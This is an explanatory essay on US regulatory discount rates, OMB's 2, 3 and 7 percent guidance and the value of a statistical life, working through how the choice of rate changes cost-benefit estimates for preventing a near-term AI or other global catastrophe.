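# US regulatory discount rates and the value of preventing a near-term AI catastrophe

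## What discounting does and which federal rules govern it

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an analyst shrinks a future benefit or cost to compare it with one today. US federal agencies use discount rates to judge whether a regulation is worth its cost, because a rule's costs usually start at once and its benefits often come years later. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rates in written guidance. It set a rate of 7 percent in 1992, switched to two rates, 3 and 7 percent, in 2003, moved to 2 percent in November 2023, and returned to 3 and 7 percent in 2025.

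An AI catastrophe here means mass death from advanced AI systems, up to and including human extinction. Rules meant to prevent one would likewise require developers to pay for safety tests or slower releases now, while any deaths avoided would lie years or decades ahead. How much does the choice among discount rates of 2, 3 and 7 percent change the value an agency would put on preventing such a catastrophe? If the danger falls within a few decades, in which cases does that choice still determine whether a rule is worth its cost?

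### Present value

Discounting turns a future amount into its present value, meaning what that amount is worth today. For a benefit B that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 7 percent, $1,000 due in ten years has a present value of 1,000 / 1.07^10, or $508, because $508 saved today at 7 percent interest would grow to $1,000 in ten years. The same $1,000 is worth $744 today at 3 percent and $820 at 2 percent.

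All of these rates are real, meaning that analysts adjust for inflation before discounting. In an example from a 2024 White House issue brief on discounting, a policy will yield $103 in a year and inflation is 3 percent, so the benefit is $100 in today's purchasing power. A 2 percent discount rate then reduces it to $98. Discounting would still apply if prices never rose, though people often conflate it with the inflation adjustment.

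The term 1/(1 + r)^t is the discount factor, the share of a future amount that survives discounting. Because the rate compounds, small differences between rates become large ones over long periods:

| Years until the benefit arrives | Factor at 2 percent | Factor at 3 percent | Factor at 7 percent | 2 percent factor divided by 7 percent factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
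| 20 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.034 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.052 | 0.00115 | 120 |

The last column is (1.07/1.02)^t, which grows by about 4.9 percent with each year of delay. Moving from 7 percent to 2 percent therefore multiplies the present value of a benefit ten years away by 1.6, and of one a century away by 120. A benefit loses half its present value about every 10 years at 7 percent, every 23 years at 3 percent and every 35 years at 2 percent.

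Whether the discount rate changes a decision depends on the case. OMB's *Guidelines and Discount Rates for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Federal Programs* (1992) includes a worked example of a ten-year program that costs $140 in total, mostly in the first five years, and brings in $230, mostly from the fifth year on. Without discounting, the gain is $90. At 7 percent it is $36.01 (benefits of $142.41 less costs of $106.40). The same yearly figures give a gain of about $62 at 3 percent and $71 at 2 percent. The gain at 2 percent is about twice the gain at 7 percent, but the program is worth doing at all of these rates. The gain disappears only when the rate reaches roughly 17.5 percent.

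Longer delays can reverse the verdict. The White House brief takes figures from a Congressional Budget Office study of Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and asks whether covering a child pays for itself through the taxes that the child later pays as an adult. A year of coverage costs the federal government about $1,700 up front, and the extra tax receipts stay near zero for the first two decades. At 2 or 3 percent the receipts more than repay the cost, and at 7 percent they don't. A second example in the brief concerns a vaccine that prevents cervical cancer some 40 years after the injection. It values the benefit at $4,500 when it arrives, which is about $300 today at 7 percent and, by the same formula, about $2,040 at 2 percent. (The White House economists wrote the brief to defend the 2 percent rate then in force, and they picked examples with very long delays. Their arithmetic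 is right, but the examples come from the end of the table where the rate matters most.)

### Two reasons to discount

Economists have two main rationales for discounting, and these lead to different rates.

One reason to discount is time preference. People generally prefer a benefit sooner to the same benefit later, partly because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will matter less. Their saving and borrowing show how strong the preference is. The social rate of time preference is the rate at which society as a whole trades consumption now for consumption later. Analysts usually estimate it from the interest on safe government bonds. The 2 and 3 percent rates are both based on this idea.

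The other is the opportunity cost of capital. A company can't invest the money it spends complying with a rule, so it loses the return that money would have earned. On this view, a policy should do at least as well as the investment it displaces. This is the basis for the 7 percent rate, which OMB chose in 1992 to approximate the average pretax return on private investment.

Suppose a rule costs $100 today and produces a single benefit in ten years. If the whole $100 comes out of investments that would have returned 7 percent, the benefit has to reach $197 for society to break even. If it all comes out of consumption, and people would trade consumption over time at 2 percent, $122 is enough. Real rules displace some of each, as the 1992 guidance acknowledges, so neither figure is quite right. The guidance describes a method that is better in principle, the shadow price of capital, a multiplier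 that converts lost investment into the consumption it would eventually have paid for. If a dollar of lost investment would have yielded consumption with a present value of $1.50, the analyst counts that dollar as $1.50 and then discounts everything at the lower consumption rate. Unlike the flat 7 percent rate, this method requires the analyst to know how much of each cost and benefit falls on investment, and agencies need OMB's agreement before using it instead of the flat rate.

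Under the 1992 text, agencies should also calculate the result at a rate above 7 percent when a regulation's main cost is to reduce business investment. Limits on training large AI models could well qualify, since much of the spending they prevented would be on chips and data centers.

Doubt about whether a catastrophe will happen belongs in the probability estimates, not in the discount rate. OMB tells agencies to weight each outcome by its probability and add up the results, and it advises against adjusting the discount rate for a project's special risks. It also asks for objective probability estimates wherever possible, which are hard to produce for an event that has never happened.

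### Putting a dollar value on deaths avoided

Agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to compare deaths avoided with compliance costs. The VSL is the total people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that add up to one expected death avoided, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death. The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), as updated in March 2026.

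A low-probability disaster fits fairly easily into this scheme. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a million Americans and a rule lowers its probability by 1 in 1,000. The rule then avoids 1,000 expected deaths, worth $14.2 billion at DOT's figure. If the catastrophe would have come in year 20, the present value of the rule's benefit is $9.6 billion at 2 percent, $7.9 billion at 3 percent and $3.7 billion at 7 percent. In a population of some 340 million, the rule lowers each person's risk by about 1 in 340,000, which is the kind of small change the VSL is meant to value. The same cut in the probability of extinction would lower everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000, a much larger change for which the VSL is less suited.

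Three details of federal practice affect such sums.

- An agency cannot escape discounting by leaving deaths in units of deaths. OMB says that agencies should discount all future benefits and costs, including those without a dollar value.
- The 1992 guidance has agencies focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. Most of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe would therefore sit outside the headline figure.
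- The VSL itself rises over time. DOT put it at $9.1 million for 2012 and adjusts it for both prices and real incomes. The part of the rise that comes from real incomes works against the discount rate: if the VSL grew by 1 percent a year after inflation, discounting future deaths at 7 percent would have about the same effect as discounting them at 6 percent with a constant VSL.

### OMB, OIRA and the two circulars

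OMB is the part of the Executive Office of the President that prepares the federal budget and oversees agencies' regulations. The regulatory oversight is done mostly by one of its branches, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). Both offices' authority over rules comes largely from *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Under the order, agencies send OIRA their significant regulatory actions, which include rules likely to have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more and rules that raise novel legal or policy issues. A serious federal rule on advanced AI would almost certainly meet at least one of these criteria.

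The order does not cover most rules that concern military or foreign affairs functions, though it does cover controls on the export of non-defense goods. It also exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from OIRA's review. President Trump moved to end that exemption in February 2025 with an order on presidential supervision of those agencies (Federal Register, 2025).

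OMB tells agencies how to do the analysis in two circulars. Circular A-4 covers regulations. It specifies what an agency should count as a cost or benefit when it proposes a rule, and what discount rate it should use. The White House's archived OIRA page, *Regulatory Matters*, lists a version dated September 17, 2003 and a replacement dated November 9, 2023. OMB restored the 2003 version in 2025. Circular A-94 covers federal spending, such as a research program or a new building. OMB replaced its 1992 text in November 2023 and restored it in April 2025 through *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). The 1992 text also applies to regulatory analysis because it is older than A-4, but A-4 is now the main guide for rules. An agency that wants to require safety tests from AI developers therefore reports its results at 3 and 7 percent under A-4. If it wants to pay for a testing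 program out of its own budget, it uses 7 percent as the base case under A-94.

Agencies must follow these documents when they analyze a rule, but the analysis alone doesn't determine whether the rule is adopted. The 1993 White House order requires "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs", and agencies must consider benefits that are hard to quantify. It tells them to choose the approach with the largest net benefits, unless a statute requires something else. The estimates still matter, because OIRA can send a weak analysis back. But an agency could adopt an AI rule whose quantified costs exceed its quantified benefits at a 7 percent discount rate if Congress had ordered it to, or if it had good reasons to think the unquantified benefits made up the difference. A rule with an enormous present value can also be abandoned for reasons unrelated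 to discounting.

A-94 also has a second set of rates, which are easy to mistake for the regulatory ones. OMB publishes them in an appendix each year, based on what the Treasury pays to borrow. For 2026, the real rates run from 1.1 percent for three years to 2.0 percent for 20 or 30 years (OMB 2026). The top rate happens to match the default in the 2023 version of A-4, but the accompanying memo rules out using these rates in regulatory analysis or in benefit-cost analysis of public investment. They are for choosing between leasing and buying, and for cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to reach the same goal. For example, an agency that had already decided to run an AI testing program, and was choosing between two laboratories that would do the job equally well, would discount their costs at these lower rates.

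## 1992 to 2022: from 7 percent to 3 and 7 percent, and the case for declining rates

### The cut to 7 percent in 1992

The government set the official discount rate at 10 percent in 1969, when it first gave agencies guidance on benefit-cost analysis, according to Resources for the Future's explainer *Discounting for Public Benefit-Cost Analysis*. OMB kept that rate in a 1972 version of Circular A-94 and described it as the average return on private investment, before taxes and after inflation. In October 1992, OMB replaced the 1972 version and cut the rate to 7 percent. OMB still based the rate on the pretax return on private investment, but its estimate of that return was now lower. The cut raised the present value of a benefit 10 years away by about a third and quadrupled that of a benefit 50 years away.

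The 7 percent figure comes from the national accounts. Economists divide the income that owners of capital receive in a year by the value of that capital, including houses, offices, machinery and inventories. *Discounting for Public Policy* (2017), a brief by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, puts the average for 1947 to 2014 at 7.1 percent, with no clear long-run trend.

Despite that stability, the estimates involve some guesswork. When a plumber owns a van and a workshop, someone has to decide how much of the profit is a return on the equipment and how much is pay for the plumber's work. OMB also needs the return on the next investment a company would have made, because that is what a new rule displaces, but the accounts give the average return on everything companies already own. That average is too high if companies take their best opportunities first, but it could also be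 too low because it includes old investments that went bad.

Some parts of government did not use OMB's rate. The economists Coleman Bazelon and Kent Smetters, in a 1999 paper cited in *A History of Discount Rates and Their Use by Government Agencies*, observed that in many cases federal agencies did not discount at all. Congress's budget planning treats a dollar spent next year like a dollar spent today and ignores most effects beyond five or ten years. Bazelon and Smetters compared ignoring those later effects to applying an infinite discount rate to them.

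### Why OMB asked for two rates in 2003

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB kept 7 percent and told agencies to report results at 3 percent as well. The 7 percent rate suits a rule that mainly displaces private investment, and the 3 percent rate suits one that mainly raises consumer prices.

OMB based the 3 percent rate on government bonds. Since 1973, ten-year Treasury notes had yielded an average of 8.1 percent a year and consumer prices had risen by 5.0 percent a year, which left a real return of 3.1 percent.

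The 3 percent figure depends on the period chosen, although its calculation is simpler than the one behind 7 percent and bond yields are easy to observe. The period includes all of the 1980s, when real interest rates were so high that the Council of Economic Advisers calls the decade an aberration. The figure also depends on the treatment of taxes. Resources for the Future describes 3 percent as an after-tax rate, but OMB calculated it from yields before income tax. A saver who paid 25 percent tax on 8.1 percent interest would have kept about 6.1 percent, or 1.1 percent after inflation. On that reading, ordinary savers could trade present for future consumption at a rate much closer to 1 percent than to 3.

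Why not blend the two figures into one? Economists have a formula for rules that displace both investment and consumption:

blended rate = a × (return on displaced investment) + b × (return to savers) + c × (cost of foreign borrowing)

Here a, b and c are the shares of the rule's cost that come from each source, and they add up to 1. If half the cost comes from investment that would have earned 7 percent, and half from consumption that people discount at 3 percent, the blended rate is 5 percent.

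Economists disagree about both the shares and the returns. Burgess (2018), in *The Appropriate Measure of the Social Discount Rate*, defends a blended rate of about 7 percent for the United States. Leaving foreign borrowing aside, a blend can reach 7 percent only if displaced investment earns more than that, since savers earn less. His position therefore requires a higher return on investment than the 7.1 percent average in the Council's brief. Other economists would discount everything at the consumption rate and account for displaced investment separately, using the shadow price of capital.

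John Graham ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006, when OMB wrote the 2003 guidance. He and Paul Noe, his counselor, write in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (2026) that OMB did not recommend a single rate because economists had no consensus on the right one. They acknowledge that they may be biased about practices they helped to establish, but the circular is consistent with their account. Readers who see results at both 3 and 7 percent can tell how much the choice of rate matters for a particular rule, which they could not tell from a single result at a compromise rate of 5 percent.

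But a wide range of rules can pass at 3 percent and fail at 7 percent. Suppose a rule costs $100 today and produces one benefit in 20 years. The benefit has to reach $181 to justify the cost at 3 percent, and $387 at 7 percent, so a rule with a $250 benefit passes only at the lower rate. OMB gave agencies no formula for settling such cases. As in 1992, it also suggested an extra test at a rate above 7 percent for some rules, noting that corporate capital had earned about 10 percent in the 1990s.

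### Does an agency discount lives or money?

Many of the benefits that agencies discount are deaths avoided, and critics objected to discounting them. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, complained in *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* that discounting presumes a life saved today is worth more than a life saved tomorrow. It was especially worried about rules to prevent cancer, since the deaths they avoid would often occur decades after exposure.

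In its 2003 circular, OMB conceded that a saved life cannot be invested to save more lives later, but noted that the resources that would have saved it can be. OMB added that people generally prefer health gains now to the same gains later, and it reported a professional consensus that analysts should discount health effects at the same rate as costs.

It also argued that discounting money but not lives would justify endless delay. Suppose $10 million saves ten lives whenever the government spends it, and an analyst discounts only the money, at 3 percent. Waiting a year reduces the present value of the cost to $9.7 million for the same ten lives, so waiting looks better. The same is true every year, so the government never acts.

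This argument works well for a vaccination program, which will still be available next year. It is weaker for a disaster that might happen before then. A government that delays preventing an AI catastrophe could lose the chance to prevent it, so it has a reason to act sooner even if its analysts never discount lives.

The law professors Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell made the fullest case for discounting in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits* (2007). They argue that agencies discount the money people would pay to reduce their risks, not lives, as the phrase "discounting lives" suggests. People could invest that money or spend it on something else.

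Richard Revesz, a law professor who later ran OIRA under President Biden, had argued in *Environmental Regulation, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Discounting of Human Lives* (1999) that discounting human lives raises two separate problems. He accepted discounting, with some adjustments, when the person exposed is also the person harmed, as when someone breathes in a carcinogen today and dies of it in 20 years. He thought there was no such justification for discounting the lives of later generations.

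The table helps show where the money argument works. It uses DOT's $14.2 million value of a statistical life, held constant in real terms.

| When the death would occur | Present value of avoiding it at 3 percent | At 7 percent | Future deaths that count as much as one today, at 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $10.6 million | $7.2 million | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| In 200 years | $38,400 | $19 | 369 | 753,000 |

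For the death 10 years off, DOT's figure implies that a person would pay $142 at that time to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Someone who can earn 3 percent only has to set aside $106 now to have $142 in 10 years. If a rule charged that person $130 today for the same protection, they could reasonably prefer to keep the money, invest it and have more than $142 when the risk arrived. Because the people who pay are the people who benefit, discounting describes a choice they would make for themselves and doesn't treat anyone's life as less valuable.

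The same arithmetic applies to the death 200 years from now, since $19 invested at 7 percent for 200 years grows to $14.2 million. But here the people who would save the $19 are not the people who would die, and we can't ask the victims what they would pay. No one has set up a fund to pay them or their families, and no one could guarantee that it would survive two centuries of wars and legislation, let alone earn 7 percent throughout. Even if rising incomes increased the value of a statistical life by 1 percent a year, making it about seven times higher by then, avoiding the death would be worth only about $138 today.

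Burgess defends his rate by arguing that a policy that passes the test is a potential Pareto improvement, meaning that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Gains and losses from many policies may roughly even out within one generation, but over 200 years the compensation is only hypothetical. Sunstein and Rowell accept that discounting can leave future people badly treated. But they argue that refusing to discount is a poor remedy, because it does not ensure that future people end up better off overall. They think governments should decide directly what they owe to later generations.

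That reply seems right about how to make the decision, but it means the discounted figure alone can't settle it. An official who saw $19 in a summary table would have no reason to suspect an unresolved moral question behind it. Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe in the next few decades are already alive, so the money argument applies fairly well to them, but it does not cover the descendants they would have had.

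### The 2003 provision for future generations

OMB recognized this problem in the 2003 circular, writing that people's impatience about their own consumption may be a bad guide to choices between generations, since future citizens cannot take part in today's decisions. It told agencies that they "might consider" an additional calculation at a "lower but positive discount rate" if their rules would have important effects on later generations. OMB did not require this calculation or name a rate for it.

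OMB also gave reasons for caution about using a lower rate for distant effects. Future generations will probably be richer, so favoring them would move resources from poorer people to richer ones. A lower rate might also make a rule look better merely because the agency waited a year to analyze it.

The case for a lower rate starts from an equation that the Council of Economic Advisers takes from the economist Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

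discount rate = δ + γg

The term δ is pure time preference, the extra weight given to present wellbeing just because it is present. The term g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. Ramsey set δ at zero because he thought it wrong to favor one generation over another. Even then, the discount rate is usually above zero. If growth is 1.5 percent, the rate is 1.5 percent when γ is 1 and 3 percent when γ is 2. In its 2003 circular, OMB reported estimates from the 1990s of 1 to 3 percent for an analyst who treats all generations' wellbeing equally. An agency can therefore discount future dollars while giving future people's wellbeing full weight, but it would be very hard to arrive at 7 percent this way.

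Agencies sometimes used the lower rates that OMB had allowed. In 2010, a federal working group estimating the damage from carbon dioxide emissions included results at 2.5 percent, although its central estimates still used 3 percent.

### Why uncertainty makes the rate decline

A separate argument for lower rates in the distant future does not depend on any view about fairness between generations. The economist Martin Weitzman made it in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), and OMB summarized it in the 2003 circular.

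Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over the next century. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent for the whole period. The present value of a benefit depends on the discount factor, so the expected present value comes from averaging the factors at the two rates rather than the rates themselves. For a benefit 100 years away, the factor is 0.370 at 1 percent and 0.001 at 7 percent, with an average of 0.185. A constant rate of 1.7 percent would produce the same factor, compared with the 4 percent average of the two rates.

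| Years until the benefit arrives | Factor at 1 percent | Factor at 7 percent | Average factor | Equivalent constant rate | Factor at a flat 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.508 | 0.707 | 3.5 percent | 0.676 |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.034 | 0.321 | 2.3 percent | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.001 | 0.185 | 1.7 percent | 0.020 |

The equivalent rate falls because the 7 percent case contributes less and less to the average as the horizon lengthens. After 100 years, nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1 percent. The equivalent rate then depends heavily on whether the 1 percent should have been 0.5 or 2, and hardly at all on whether the 7 percent should have been 6 or 8. At still longer horizons, it approaches the lowest rate that has a real chance of being correct.

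The result depends on interest rates tending to stay high or low once they get there. If the rate were drawn afresh every year, with a 50 percent chance of 1 percent and a 50 percent chance of 7, high and low years would mostly cancel out and the equivalent rate would stay at about 3.9 percent. In *Discounting the Distant Future* (2003), Richard Newell and William Pizer looked for evidence of this persistence in two centuries of US interest rates. In their random-walk model, where each year's rate starts from the previous one, the equivalent rate for each additional year falls from 4 percent today to 2 percent after 100 years and 1 percent after 200. The decline is slower in a model they fitted in which rates drift back toward an average. The choice between such models remains a weak point, since two centuries is not a long record for forecasting the next two.

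Property prices are a different kind of evidence. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can choose between owning a home permanently and buying a lease that runs out after a fixed period, sometimes more than a century. The price difference measures what buyers would pay today for the home's value after the lease ends. Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel found that households discount these distant returns at less than 2.6 percent a year, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

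A more technical objection is that the same uncertainty seems to justify a higher rate if Weitzman's calculation is reversed. He calculated what a future benefit is worth today, but one could also calculate what $1 invested today will be worth in 100 years. At 1 percent it grows to $2.70 and at 7 percent to $868. The average is $435, which corresponds to a constant rate of 6.3 percent. Christian Gollier, who had raised this puzzle, worked out a solution with Weitzman in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). An extra dollar matters more to people in a poor future than in a rich one. When the calculation includes that difference, the two methods agree, and the long-run rate declines toward its lowest possible value.

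OMB worried that a rule would look better merely because the agency waited. This happens if analysts restart the schedule every year, so that the low rates are always the same distance away, but tying the low rates to particular calendar years avoids it. The Council says more formally that rates can differ between years without inconsistency, as long as the trade-off between two given dates does not change just because time has passed.

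In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked twelve economists how it should discount effects on future generations. Kenneth Arrow, Weitzman and colleagues gave the panel's views in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (2012). They found the theoretical case for a declining rate persuasive but did not agree on one method for estimating the schedule. Britain and France had already adopted declining schedules. The British rate was 3.5 percent for the first 30 years and fell in steps to 1 percent after 300 years. The French rate was 4 percent for the first 30 years and declined to slightly above 2 percent after 500 years. The United States had no official declining schedule until November 2023.

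Declining rates make less difference for a near-term AI catastrophe than for effects 100 years away. In the example with 1 and 7 percent, the average factor at year 20 is 0.54, compared with 0.46 at a flat 4 percent, so the present value rises by only about 18 percent. Under the British or French schedule it would not have risen, because neither rate falls in the first 30 years. A declining schedule matters mainly for effects long after the catastrophe, including the lives of people who would never exist if it happened.

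### Falling interest rates and the 2017 review

By 2017 the evidence behind the 3 percent rate had changed, because real interest rates had been falling since the mid-1980s in the United States and other rich countries. The government's forecast of the long-run real return on ten-year Treasury notes was 3.5 percent in 1992, 3.3 percent in 2003 and 1.4 percent by January 2017. The Congressional Budget Office then expected 1.2 percent, and the Blue Chip survey of private forecasters 1.5 percent. In its January 2017 brief, the Council of Economic Advisers concluded that the lower official rate should be at most 2 percent.

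The Council was less sure why rates had fallen. It mentioned slower productivity growth, which fits Ramsey's equation, along with aging populations and shifts in global saving. It did not think the 2008 financial crisis could fully explain the decline, since rates had already been falling for nearly 20 years by then.

The Council thought the 7 percent rate was probably too high as well, but its argument was less direct because the measured return on capital had stayed around 7 percent while the return on safe bonds fell. The Council asked what could explain the growing gap. One possibility was measurement error, in which case analysts should put more weight on interest rates, which they can observe directly. Another was that companies faced less competition and earned more from their market power. Part of the 7 percent would then be monopoly profit, which society does not lose when a rule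 displaces an investment. Some of the gap could also be compensation for risk, and economists have argued since the 1960s about whether governments should count that in their discount rates.

The following year, Burgess examined similar national accounts data, saw no long-term decline and kept his rate at about 7 percent. The Council's case for reducing the 3 percent rate was strong, because OMB had based that rate on bond yields, which had fallen. Its case against 7 percent was suggestive, because it gave several reasons why the true figure might be lower but could not estimate their combined size. It proposed no replacement for the 7 percent rate.

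The Council called a review of Circular A-4 overdue. It published the brief in the last month of the Obama administration, and OMB left both rates in place for almost seven more years.

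## 2004 to 2023: cost-benefit estimates for extinction and AI catastrophe

While agencies were applying the 3 and 7 percent rates to pollution limits and safety standards, a few scholars tried applying cost-benefit analysis to human extinction. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge known for bringing economics into law, made an early attempt in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He covered asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism, but said little about AI. Edward Parson wrote in his review of the book, *The Big One* (2007), that Posner set aside the danger from superintelligent machines because it would take decades of scientific advances to become real.

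### Putting a price on extinction

Posner estimated the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. He multiplied $50,000 per life by a world population of 6 billion to get $300 trillion. He then doubled that figure as a rough allowance for people who would never be born, instead of discounting future generations year by year.

Posner did discount over the ten-year life of the particle collider he was evaluating, at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that collisions there could create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that would convert the matter around it into more strangelets until it consumed the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely. Posner used a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, which makes the expected loss $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate. The collider cost $1.7 billion in present value, and he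 valued its scientific benefits at $2.1 billion. Including the strangelet risk therefore changed a net benefit of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million.

The discount rate has little effect on the size of that risk. By the same formula, ten years of expected losses are worth $421 million at 7 percent, $512 million at 3 percent and $539 million at 2 percent.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) gave future people much more weight by counting their lives without discounting. Using asteroid defense as his example, he argued that preventing even a very unlikely extinction could be worth a great deal because the benefit includes the value of all future human lives.

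*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop Europe's Large Hadron Collider in court, values a year of life at $129,000 and assumes that 6 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 5 billion years. The loss from extinction is then $3.87 septillion, a 25-digit number. At a 3 percent discount rate, the same life-years are worth about $26 quadrillion, which is smaller by a factor of 150 million. For a total like Matheny's, whether to discount at all matters much more than the choice among the official rates, since the figure is $39 quadrillion at 2 percent and $11 quadrillion at 7 percent.

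The usual objection to such prices is that they rest on one guess stacked on another. *The Black Hole Case* reruns Posner's collider estimate with $350 million a year in benefits instead of $250 million, and $35,000 per life instead of $50,000. Posner had admitted to plucking the $250 million out of the air, so the new inputs are no less defensible than his. With them, the collider gains $1.1 billion instead of losing $100 million. (The rerun seems to leave out Posner's doubling for future people. Restoring it lowers the gain to about $0.9 billion, so the reversal stands.)

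Posner's $50,000 is the weakest of these guesses. Studies of wages in dangerous jobs suggested about $5 million per life, but he divided that by 100 for probabilities below 1 in a million because he thought people would accept very small risks for much less than the figure implies. Parson examines his three arguments for the cut and finds none persuasive. The cut also leads Posner to put a higher value on preventing a smaller disaster than on preventing extinction. He considered an asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people and was likely enough that the cut did not apply, so he valued those lives at $2 million each. The total is $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for the death of everyone.

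Parson shows that the probability is just as easy to change. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, had put the upper limit for a strangelet disaster at 1 in 500 million a year. If Posner had used that number, his estimate of the risk's cost would have been $10 million instead of $500 million. A conventional value of life would have made the $500 million estimate 40 to 100 times larger. Choosing a 2 percent rather than a 7 percent discount rate has a much smaller effect, a factor of about 1.3.

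Deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction also requires an estimate of how much a given program would lower its probability, as well as a price for extinction itself. Posner mostly didn't estimate that reduction. As Parson points out, if nothing available can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the outcome. If a cheap measure would eliminate the risk, the right amount may be far below the expected loss.

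### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley do make such an estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which they first posted in 2023 and revised in 2025 as a chapter of Oxford University Press's *Essays on Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their catastrophe policy on it, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people today for tiny reductions in extinction risk, which voters would not accept. They also object to how Matheny and others count future generations when measuring a program's cost-effectiveness and then judge the result by thresholds from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

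They therefore count only American lives, use the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL), and discount at OMB's rates. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together. Based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if it is the same in every decade, although they note reasons to think this decade is safer than later ones.

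Their package of programs would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The individual items add up to $319.6 billion, nearly all of it for biological threats:

- $176.4 billion to fund the Biden administration's pandemic preparedness plan for ten years
- $122.4 billion to monitor wastewater and waterways across the country for new pathogens
- $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention
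- up to $10 billion to reduce nuclear risk
- up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance

The calculation then has five steps.

1. The package lowers the probability of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.
2. The world's population will be below 9 billion, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would kill at least 5 in 9 Americans, if everyone is equally exposed. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
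3. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths avoided.
4. At $7 million per death, the low end of the department's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
5. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of year 10, its present value at 7 percent is $1.27 trillion / 1.07^10, or $646 billion.

These inputs are the standard case. Even if the government pays the full $400 billion on the first day, the package has a net benefit of $246 billion and returns $1.60 for every dollar spent.

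The package costs the average American about $1,200 and provides a risk reduction worth about $1,960 after discounting. Spread over ten years, that reduction is about 1 in 18,000 a year. Economists often measure the VSL with risks of around 1 in 10,000 a year, so Shulman and Thornley can use the conventional value without Posner's speculative adjustment.

Most of the other choices in the standard case are cautious. It leaves out foreigners, as well as disasters that would kill fewer than 5 billion people. (It does include Americans not yet born, but about 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to people already alive.)

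Shulman and Thornley think more realistic inputs are a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million, and a 3 percent discount rate. These inputs give a benefit of $8.05 trillion and a benefit-cost ratio above 20. Most of the increase in the ratio comes from the larger cut in risk, which multiplies it by 5. The higher VSL multiplies it by 1.7 and the lower discount rate by 1.5.

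The ratio of 20 is less reliable than the ratio of 1.6, partly because it assumes a more effective package. It also relies on a benefit of $8.05 trillion, which is about $24,400 per American, or nearly $100,000 for a family of four. The VSL is supposed to reflect what people would pay, and many families could not pay that much for any reduction in risk. But the package costs only $400 billion, so it would still pass a cost-benefit test if the true benefit were a small fraction of $8.05 trillion.

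### The standard case at 2 and 3 percent

The next table repeats the standard case at the other two official rates. Shulman and Thornley calculated the $646 billion figure, and the other figures are calculated here from their inputs.

| | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value of the benefit | $1.04 trillion | $945 billion | $646 billion |
| Gain after paying $400 billion | $642 billion | $545 billion | $246 billion |
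| Benefit per dollar of cost | $2.60 | $2.40 | $1.60 |
| Break-even delay | 58 years | 39 years | 17 years |
| Smallest cut in risk that covers the cost | 0.038 points | 0.042 points | 0.062 points |

The package passes the cost-benefit test at all three discount rates. Lowering the rate from 7 percent to 2 percent multiplies the present value by 1.6, the usual effect for a benefit ten years away.

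The break-even delay is the number of years a benefit can be postponed before its present value falls below the cost. For a benefit B, a cost C paid today and a discount rate r:

break-even delay = ln(B / C) / ln(1 + r)

In the standard case, the benefit B is $1.27 trillion and the cost C is $400 billion. Counting from 2025, the discounted benefit covers the cost at 7 percent only if it arrives by about 2042. At 3 percent it can arrive as late as 2064, and at 2 percent as late as 2083. The discount rate can therefore determine whether the package is worth its cost when the danger is more than 17 years away, but not when it is ten years away. With Shulman and Thornley's preferred risk cut and VSL, the benefit can arrive much later and still cover the cost, up to 49 years out at 7 percent, 112 at 3 percent and 167 at 2 percent.

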